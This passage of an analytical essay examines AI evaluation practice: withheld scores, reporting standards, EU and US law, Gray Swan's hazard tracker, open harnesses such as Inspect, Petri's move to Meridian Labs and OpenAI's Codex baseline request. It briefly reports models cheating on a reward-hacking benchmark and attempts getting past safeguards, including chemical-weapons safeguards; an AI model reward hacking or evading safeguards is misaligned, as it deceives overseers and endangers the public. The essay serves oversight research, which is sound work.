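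The direction of each error also matters. The plain prompt that Larkfield substituted for its private one should have lowered the outsider's score, and so should safeguards that were on only in the outsider's run, so neither can explain why that score is higher than Larkfield's.

If none of these explanations holds up, the claim is probably wrong. Larkfield may still have made it honestly, for example if a tool failed without anyone noticing. Disagreements of this kind are common. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases.

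### What kind of claim the developer made

The claim "Heron solves under 20 percent" could mean several things. OpenAI gives three purposes for an evaluation: measuring capability, comparing models and testing safeguards. Each purpose calls for different evidence as well as a different harness. The table applies the three purposes to Larkfield.

| What Larkfield means | What it should report | What the 31 percent result would show |
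|---|---|---|
| Capability: even a capable user could not get Heron above 20 percent | The strongest credible set-up, its cost, and why it represents such a user | The claim is wrong if the successes are genuine, whatever harness produced them |
| Comparison: Heron scores under 20 percent in a fixed set-up, and a rival scores more | The shared tasks, tools, grader and budget, and their known limitations | The claim is wrong only if the outsider used the same set-up |
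| Safeguards: attackers can't get Heron above 20 percent while its protections are on | The kind of attacker, the attack used, the safeguards tested and the effort allowed | The claim is wrong only if the same safeguards were on |

Larkfield could defend a comparison, but not a capability claim, by saying that the outsider used a larger budget, because a real user could use the same budget. A developer that doesn't specify which claim it is making can switch to the comparison, which is easier to defend, after a critic publishes a rerun.

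Reruns are also better at refuting a capability claim than at confirming it. If the outsider had scored 12 percent, that would have only weakly supported Larkfield's claim, because a better harness might have produced a higher score.

A low success rate may not be reassuring even when it is correct. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success when an attacker could try repeatedly. At $10 an attempt and a 19 percent success rate, an attacker would pay about $53 per success. That average doesn't show that Heron can never solve some tasks, but many criminals could afford the others.

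OpenAI's categories leave out claims about a model's tendencies, such as whether it would deceive its users, and the company says this needs more work. Claims about *uplift*, meaning how much a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't, are also difficult to check by rerunning the tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) sought comments in November on a draft about measuring uplift. An uplift study may compare people who have the model with people who don't, so an outsider would need volunteers as well as the code to repeat it.

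### What a report should disclose

OpenAI wants evaluation reports to state the claim, describe the tasks, and identify the model, its safeguards and the harness. They should also give the budget and the elicitation methods, and explain how the evaluators checked for problems such as contamination and reward hacking. A developer can provide most of this without publishing a score. Larkfield's statement might look like this (the entries are invented):

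```
claim       capability: under 20% of tasks with strong elicitation
tasks       version 1.2; 200 tasks, a random 100 of them public
system      Heron, dated version; safeguards off; private prompt
budget      200 steps and 20 million tokens; one submission per task
runs        three, number fixed in advance; all three under 20%
checks      two people read every success; shortcuts count as failures
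withheld    exact scores, logs, system prompt
seen by     one outside assessor, who read all three logs
```

The "runs" and "seen by" lines are not on OpenAI's list. They cover discarded runs and the use of a different version, which readers can't rule out from the public harness.

Other standards address parts of this problem. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft voluntary guide to choosing benchmarks, running them, and reporting the results. Under its first practice, evaluators define their objectives, which would stop Larkfield from switching between claims. However, the draft concentrates on what models can do. In a comment on it, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy alone is not enough and urged NIST to include properties such as reliability. The July guidance from the international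 network of government institutes, NAAIMES (2026), excludes safeguard tests and the interpretation of results, so it would help an outsider run a test like Larkfield's but not decide what 31 percent means.

STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, covers chemical and biological evaluations in the reports developers publish with their models. It calls for an example question, details of elicitation and grading, a comparison with human performance, and a statement of what result would have led the developer to a different conclusion. That statement would be useful in any safety claim. If Larkfield had said in advance that it would add safeguards at 25 percent, readers would know why a difference between 19 and 31 matters.

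Every Eval Ever, by Batzner and colleagues, is a common format and public database for evaluation results. Each record describes one run and is labeled with who carried it out, whether the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor. If a setting is unknown, it is marked as missing instead of being filled in with a default. When two results conflict, the database keeps both, as it does with the two LLaMA scores. A developer that publishes only its method has no run to enter, but an outsider can rerun the evaluation and add the result.

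Evaluation Cards combine those records with information about benchmarks and models, and warn readers about gaps. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 percent of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and a third party had both reported a result, 16.6 percent of the third-party reports included the required details, and none of the developers' reports did. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so most published results have no second result to check them against.

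These figures cover only what the researchers' software could collect, so some of the missing settings may be in documents it didn't read. Even so, developers that publish their scores often leave out the method. A developer that publishes a complete harness without scores gives readers information they usually don't have about other companies' results.

Reuel and colleagues limit the cards to information that is likely to appear in published material, and leave pilot runs and commitments made before testing to other systems, such as preregistration. This matters for Larkfield because a developer could fill in a card fully without mentioning the runs it discarded.

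### What the law requires

The main legal duties to report on tests of advanced models concern the developer's own findings, so publishing a harness does not satisfy them. Some of the most detailed information goes to officials instead of the public.

Companies can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, and companies that sign must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each one. The report covers the evaluation results, the tasks, the scoring and how the company elicited the model's abilities, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show officials how a test works but are too few to verify a score. A model that succeeds on 20 percent of attempts would fail all five about a third of the time,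 and one that succeeds on 31 percent would do so about 16 percent of the time.

The public is entitled only to a summary of the report, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. Companies can remove material from the summary that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Companies that don't sign the code must still document their evaluation methods and results under the Act, and the AI Office can request that documentation.

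California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new advanced model. They must also say how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to publish tasks or code. They can redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

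The California law also covers models that outsiders can't test. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of such models. The public doesn't automatically see these summaries.

A rerun could have legal consequences in California, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If Larkfield's claim fell under this law, 31 successes out of 100 would give the state's attorney general a reason to ask for the logs. The reruns and explanations in the table would help distinguish a misleading claim from an honest mistake.

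New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have made developers keep records of their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. Those records would have contained close to what an independent rerun needs, but developers would not have had to publish them. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law.

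### Can open tools replace accountability?

Critics can argue that releasing only the method lets a developer look open while avoiding scrutiny. When someone asks how its latest model did on a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer can point to a well-made public harness. Users benefit from the harness, but nobody outside the company learns the result. The developer also decides what to keep private after seeing the scores, so it can publish the reassuring ones and describe the rest as sensitive.

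Outside testing that developers arrange raises similar doubts. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports questions about the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators.

Developers can reply that publishing some results, such as lists of a model's failures, would do harm. Spies would learn from a high cyber score that an unreleased model is worth stealing, and competitors would learn what the developer is about to release. These are good reasons, but each applies only to some results. The security argument is much stronger for logs and lists of failures than for a statement like "under 20 percent". The commercial argument mostly stops applying at launch, when competitors can test the model themselves.

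Neither argument justifies keeping results from everyone. A developer can show them to a regulator or to an assessor who has agreed to keep certain details confidential. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) goes further and proposes that assessors verify or falsify developers' safety claims and report publicly. When a developer says its results are too sensitive to publish, readers can reasonably ask who else has seen them and whether that person could act on a bad result.

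The criticism is weaker for models that anyone can use. If Larkfield publishes a good harness and Heron is publicly available, an outsider can produce the missing score for about $1,000. Publishing the harness therefore makes Larkfield's claim easier to refute, which a company trying to escape scrutiny would probably avoid. The criticism is much stronger for unreleased models, because outsiders can't test them even with the code.

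It also applies less well to a government institute such as AISI, which has no model of its own to protect. Developers might give AISI less access to unreleased models if it published every score. But when AISI withholds scores, the public has to trust that it would act on a worrying result, and releasing Inspect doesn't show that it would.

A developer can answer part of the criticism by announcing, before it runs the test, what it will publish. Larkfield could promise to release one overall score for each model at launch, whatever the score is, while keeping the logs private. Readers would then notice a missing score. Without the promise, they can't tell whether Larkfield is hiding a bad result or never ran the test.

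### Gray Swan publishes the results and keeps the tasks private

The security company Gray Swan made the opposite choice to Larkfield with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026. Its researchers write the benchmarks, run new models on them and publish every result, but they keep the benchmark items private so that companies can't train on them. The tracker opened with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, and others can reuse its charts and data if they credit Gray Swan.

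Readers can therefore compare models without running any tests. On the reward-hacking benchmark, which averages results across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. To make the same comparison with Larkfield's release, a user would have to pay to test both models. Gray Swan accepts reports of errors, but readers can't check the 25 scenarios for faults because they are private.

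Readers also have to interpret the published numbers. For chemical weapons, the tracker puts the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards at 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51 percent chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once. Real attempts are probably not independent, since a request that fails once may fail every time. Readers would need the tasks and logs to measure how much repeated attempts raise the chance of success, because they can only guess at it from the published score.

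Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a policy on conflicts of interest. But it has business relationships with some of the companies it tests. It developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, and it evaluates models privately for AI laboratories. Some evidence suggests that it doesn't protect its partners. In its public hacking competition that November, it named an NVIDIA model as the easiest of 24 to break. Attacks on that model succeeded in 11.4 percent of attempts, compared with 0.3 percent for the hardest model, from OpenAI. But one unflattering result can't show that the benchmarks are fair, and NVIDIA helped choose what most of them measure.

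Gray Swan's promise to publish every result applies to the tracker, not to the evaluations it does for laboratories. If a private evaluation found a serious weakness in a model, readers of the tracker would learn about it only if the laboratory disclosed it or a public benchmark happened to reveal the same problem.

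## Who gains: smaller developers, evaluators and rivals

An outsider could test Heron for about $1,000 only because Larkfield had already paid to build the test. Free code saves every user roughly the same engineering work, but that saving matters far more to some than to others. There is good evidence that independent evaluators and government institutes use published harnesses, some evidence that large AI companies do, and very little that small ones do.

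### What free code saves

Suppose a harness costs $600,000 to build, and an organisation that couldn't get one free would have to build its own. It also pays a running cost for each model it tests, which covers computing, access fees and the people who read the logs. If F is the building cost, n the number of models and c the running cost per model, free code saves this share of the total:

F / (F + n × c)

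| Models tested | Running cost per model | Total without free code | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50,000 | $700,000 | 86% |
| 40 | $50,000 | $2.6 million | 23% |
| 2 | $1 million | $2.6 million | 23% |
| 40 | $1 million | $40.6 million | 1.5% |

The saving is $600,000 in every row. These figures are invented, but real costs can be this large. Arcadia Impact put the cost of three months of work on Inspect Evals by the equivalent of about three full-time staff at £90,000. At that rate, $600,000 would pay one person for nearly four years. A running cost of $50,000 is about the most ARC Prize spent on one run of GPT-6 Astra with its Standard harness. A million dollars per model is more plausible for a programme that adds expert attackers or an uplift study with volunteers.

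The formula assumes that the organisation would have tested its models anyway, but a small one might not have. A developer with a budget of $400,000 can't afford to build the harness. If the code is free and running it costs $50,000 per model, the developer can test eight models. It can't test any if the running cost is $1 million per model, even with free code.

Using free code also takes work. If adapting the harness costs $100,000, the saving in the first row falls from 86 to 71 percent. METR has advertised for an infrastructure engineer whose duties include running Inspect and METR's own cloud software for it. Arcadia heard from users who didn't fully trust the tests in Inspect Evals and ran their own quality checks, often duplicating each other's work.

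Some funders fund running costs separately. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a $600,000 grant in July 2026 for a "compute budget", apart from general support for the research group. Epoch also does other research, so it may not have spent all of this on evaluations, but the grant was as large as the whole building cost in the example.

### Evaluators and governments

Apollo Research had its own evaluation framework, but after trying Inspect for three months, it retired that framework and now builds all new evaluations on Inspect. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Apollo cited "features which would take us months to build ourselves", specifically secure sandboxes for agents and tools for studying a model's internal workings. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* also mentions plans to contribute to Inspect, for example by improving how it handles configuration.

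Apollo's switch to Inspect is better evidence than adoption by a newcomer would be, because Apollo gave up a framework that worked. But Apollo had already built that framework, so switching saved it only the work of future improvements.

METR also replaced a framework of its own. In AISI's announcement of the Engineering Playbook, METR's Mischa Spiegelmock calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations and says METR has built an open-source cloud platform on top of it. People tend to be generous in quotes for someone else's announcement, so the job advert is more convincing. METR had no reason to flatter AISI when hiring an engineer.

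The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has used several parts of the British software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it helped CAISI, METR and Apollo adopt its sandboxing plugins. An AISI engineer quoted in Arcadia's funding appeal says that CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, on the public code in Inspect Evals. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes its work with the developers of Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing logs that AISI built with the non-profit Meridian Labs. CAISI suggested features based on its own needs, so it could influence the tool's development.

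Evidence about other governments is less specific. AISI says other government institutions have adopted Inspect and the sandboxing plugins, but it doesn't name them in its announcement. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists Inspect in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which shows that people know about the software but not that they use it.

AISI helped METR, Apollo and CAISI with the sandboxing plugins, even though all three are expert organisations. A start-up that downloads the same code probably can't expect AISI's engineers to help install it.

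Evaluators arguably gain the most, partly because they reuse the same code on many companies' models and have no product revenue to fund the engineering. A shared framework also lets them exchange tests without converting them. Five organisations with five incompatible frameworks would need 20 conversions for each to use all the others' tests. Apollo Research argues that these benefits compound as more developers join.

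However, a lack of money may limit evaluators more than engineering does. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes METR, Apollo and Transluce as small groups that the AI industry suddenly expects to rescue it. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC. The voluntary accord that President Trump presented to AI companies in September 2026 encourages them to work with outside evaluators, but doesn't settle who will pay.

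Transluce's *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* sets a fundraising target of $11 million for one year. The $600,000 harness in the example would be about 5 percent of that. Free code also doesn't give an evaluator access to an unreleased model. Huo describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on when they deal with AI companies.

### Smaller developers

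Free code saves small developers the largest share of their costs, but it is hard to find any that say they use it. The nearest example involves Docent, Transluce's tool for searching and summarising agents' logs, which UK AISI lists among the extensions that work with Inspect. Transluce says Docent's users include some start-ups and Thinking Machines, a young AI company that has raised far more money than most start-ups. However, using Docent doesn't mean that a company also runs Inspect's tests.

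When Arcadia Impact appealed for funding in autumn 2025, it asked users of Inspect Evals for supporting statements and published all those it received. Five came from AISI staff and three from outside contributors to the code. None of the writers described testing their own company's models. Earlier that year, Arcadia had interviewed more than a dozen people who work on evaluations, at organisations including Apollo, AISI, Epoch, Cambridge and Oxford.

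Small developers may still be using the software without telling anyone. Inspect's licence doesn't require users to report their use, and a start-up gains little by announcing which test library it installed. But many small developers may not run this kind of test at all. A company that adapts an open-weight model to answer customers' questions may see no reason to run a cyberattack test in a sandbox. The available evidence doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

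A small company might also prefer to have someone else test its models. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, authorised Scale AI to evaluate models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that the aim was to open voluntary testing to companies of all sizes, while the institute had previously worked with large ones. A company could test a model once and then decide whether to share the results with government institutes.

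A service like this could spare a small developer the need for specialist staff as well as code. But FedScoop reported a plan, so its article doesn't show that small companies took up the offer. Scale AI also argued that governments would otherwise have to spend time and money building their own testing infrastructure. It had a commercial interest in saying so, and Inspect had already been free for nine months.

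The strongest argument that small developers gain is that free code could let them run tests they would otherwise skip. A company testing its model for the first time may find a serious fault, while a large laboratory that saves 1.5 percent would have run the same tests anyway. This is a good reason to expect large benefits for small developers, but there is little evidence of them so far.

### Rivals

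Large AI companies use and contribute to shared evaluation tools. By late 2024, Inspect had more than 50 contributors, and the UK AI Security Institute says they included "frontier labs", without naming any. Anthropic built Petri on Inspect. It then used Petri on its own models and in a collaboration with OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Transluce names Anthropic and Google DeepMind as users of Docent.

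These are all tools for testing models or studying their behaviour. A competitor can use Petri to look for deception in its own model, and Anthropic presumably intended to help rivals in this way.

None of these accounts mentions a Chinese laboratory, but DeepSeek clearly benefited from a different library. In its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, it said it had used prompts from simple-evals, a small evaluation library published by OpenAI, for several standard benchmarks. These included MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. DeepSeek was measuring general ability, not safety. Using OpenAI's prompts saved DeepSeek a little effort and made its scores easier for readers to compare with OpenAI's.

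It is much harder to find out whether rivals use published evaluations for training. None of the companies named here has said that it trained a model on Inspect's tests or on Petri, but that is weak evidence that none has, because AI companies seldom describe their training environments in detail. The experiments on rubrics showed that a grader can serve as a training reward.

The argument that rivals gain most therefore rests mainly on their larger budgets and their ability to copy techniques, rather than on saved engineering. Running costs limit a small evaluator's use of a freely available agent test far more than a large company's. At $10 a run, a company could generate 100,000 attempts for $1 million and train on the successful ones, while a small non-profit might struggle to pay for 1,000. The company could also copy any elicitation technique that makes its products more capable.

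However, large laboratories already have their own harnesses and training environments, and they learn little from a framework that runs any company's model. The argument is more convincing for a release that includes many hard tasks with reliable automatic graders, because those are expensive to make and directly useful for training.

### What the releaser gets back

Inspect's core library had more than 240 contributors by June 2026, nearly five times as many as in late 2024. The count doesn't measure how much work they saved AISI, because someone who fixed a spelling mistake may count the same as someone who wrote a major feature. The programmer whose grant report appears on Manifund made 28 of the accepted changes to the core library, including support for Gemini's computer-use feature, which also made one of Google's models easier to test.

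Users who never write code can help too. An AISI software engineer told Arcadia that bug reports and feature requests from users of Inspect Evals had been very useful in guiding the development of Inspect itself.

Outside help costs money because someone has to review it. By autumn 2025, Arcadia had done roughly £110,000 of work on Inspect Evals and related projects, mainly under contract to AISI. It says it also often paid contractors from its own budget. A company that publishes a harness and expects volunteers to maintain it should probably budget a similar amount.

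There is some evidence that open projects help with recruitment. Matt Fisher began as a volunteer with Arcadia's engineering group in July 2024 and became its main senior engineer on contract the following January. But organisations also lose staff. Jay Bailey left AISI and later joined Arcadia as technical lead for Inspect Evals, and JJ Allaire, who created Inspect at AISI, founded Meridian Labs. AISI no longer employs them but still benefits from their work on the shared tools.

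The releaser can also influence how other people test models. Allaire (2024), in *Case Study*, wrote that open-sourcing Inspect positions AISI as a "thought leader" and influences the standards others in the market follow. He led the project at the time, so this is better evidence of what AISI hoped for than of what it achieved.

Anthropic and OpenAI's influence over testing standards deserves more suspicion than AISI's, because both companies need their own models to do well on the tests they promote and AISI has no such model.

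### Petri's move to Meridian Labs

*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 8 May that Anthropic had transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. Anthropic said the move would help keep Petri independent of any AI laboratory, so that the industry would see its results as neutral and credible. It compared the transfer to its donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data, to the Linux Foundation.

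Anthropic had good reason to worry about how neutral Petri looked. It has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tied for the safest profile in Petri's first public comparison. AISI, a government institute, has also made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research, so it judges Anthropic's models partly with a tool Anthropic designed.

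The scenarios could favour Claude even if nobody intended them to. Anthropic's researchers probably wrote them about misbehaviour they already worried about, and Anthropic may have trained Claude to avoid the same things. Both Claude and other companies' models might have faults that the researchers didn't think to look for. The simpler explanation, that Claude behaved well, is also possible.

Outsiders can investigate whether Anthropic's choice of scenarios favors Claude without knowing anyone's motives. They could ask people unconnected with Anthropic to write a new set of scenarios, run several companies' models on both sets and compare the rankings. If Claude did much worse relative to other models on the new set, Anthropic's choice of scenarios would be a likely reason. Moving Petri to a new maintainer doesn't answer this question, because the new maintainer inherits the existing scenarios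 and scoring dimensions.

The transfer does matter for future versions. Anyone could already copy and change Petri, but most people will cite the official version, which Meridian now develops. If Anthropic wanted to drop an embarrassing dimension from that version, it would presumably have to persuade Meridian.

It is unclear who funds and governs Meridian. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology company that comments on AI governance, raised this question after the transfer. Anthropic calls Meridian a non-profit in its announcement but names neither its funders nor its board. The $957,080 grant from September 2024 listed in Open Philanthropy's *Meridian — Operating Costs* went to a different Meridian, based in Cambridge, England.

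A funder can influence a project without controlling it. If one AI company supplied most of Meridian's income, Meridian might hesitate to make a change that hurt that company's scores. Meridian could address this concern by disclosing its largest sources of income, its directors, and who approves changes to Petri's scoring.

Meridian also works on much more than Petri. Inspect's documentation now lists AISI and Meridian as joint developers, and Meridian also maintains Scout and the package that runs Claude Code and Codex inside Inspect. Sharing a maintainer makes it easier to keep the tools compatible, but it leaves many evaluators dependent on one organisation. If Meridian lost its funding, evaluators could still copy the code but would need to find someone to maintain it.

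### Codex as a baseline

In May 2026, OpenAI said it was asking people who evaluate its models' capabilities to use Codex as a "common floor", meaning they may use a stronger harness but should run at least a baseline through Codex. OpenAI reasons that people are likely to use its models through Codex, so a test with a stripped-down interface may miss what those users can do. This concern is reasonable, given how large an effect two harness features had on the ARC-AGI-3 results.

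Whether the request helps OpenAI depends on what the evaluator is measuring. If Codex raises a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI may have to add safeguards or delay a release. The same increase helps OpenAI attract customers if it appears in a comparison they read before choosing a model.

OpenAI also suggests Codex as one possible shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. Here its interest is more obvious. Suppose an evaluator gets these results (the figures are invented):

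| Model | With Codex | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | 60% | 52% |
| Anthropic's model | 50% | 58% |

Someone who reported only the Codex scores would conclude that OpenAI's model was better by 10 points, while someone who reported only the Claude Code scores would conclude that Anthropic's was better by 6. The evaluator should publish all four scores. OpenAI's advice allows this, since evaluators may use either one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance. A company's harness also doesn't always suit its own models, as Claude Code's mixed results on CORE-Bench Hard showed.

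OpenAI hopes its recommendations will inform national and international standards. A standard could apply OpenAI's reasoning fairly to everyone by requiring evaluators to test each model through the interface its customers normally use, which would mean Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's. A standard that named Codex as the harness for all models would give OpenAI control over part of its competitors' tests, because OpenAI decides how Codex changes.

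OpenAI describes the baseline as a request, and there is no sign that it has punished anyone for ignoring it. But evaluators depend on OpenAI for early access to models and for records of the models' private reasoning, so a small evaluator might find the request hard to refuse, even if it had a good scientific reason to use something else.

### Evidence that would distinguish the answers

| What researchers might find | Who it suggests gains most |
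|---|---|
| Small developers report tests run with a public harness, and had done no comparable testing before | Smaller developers |
| Evaluators test more models, or test them more thoroughly, with the same staff and computing budget | Evaluators |
| After a release, a company's scores rise on the public tasks but not on equally hard private ones | Rivals, through training |
| A company's model loses its lead when independent people write the scenarios or choose the harness | The releaser, through influence over the test |

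Download counts would be of little use for measuring who gains. A company's automated systems may install the same package thousands of times, while an evaluator may download it once and use it to test 40 models.

A survey would be more informative if it asked what each organisation would have done without the free code. Apollo and METR had working frameworks before they switched, so they would probably have kept testing without it, but at greater expense. Their benefit is well documented but may be smaller than that of a start-up that would otherwise have tested nothing. The survey would also need to include developers that tried the code and gave up. If many stopped because they couldn't pay for computing or find a suitable engineer, publishing more code would do little for them, and subsidised testing would probably help more.
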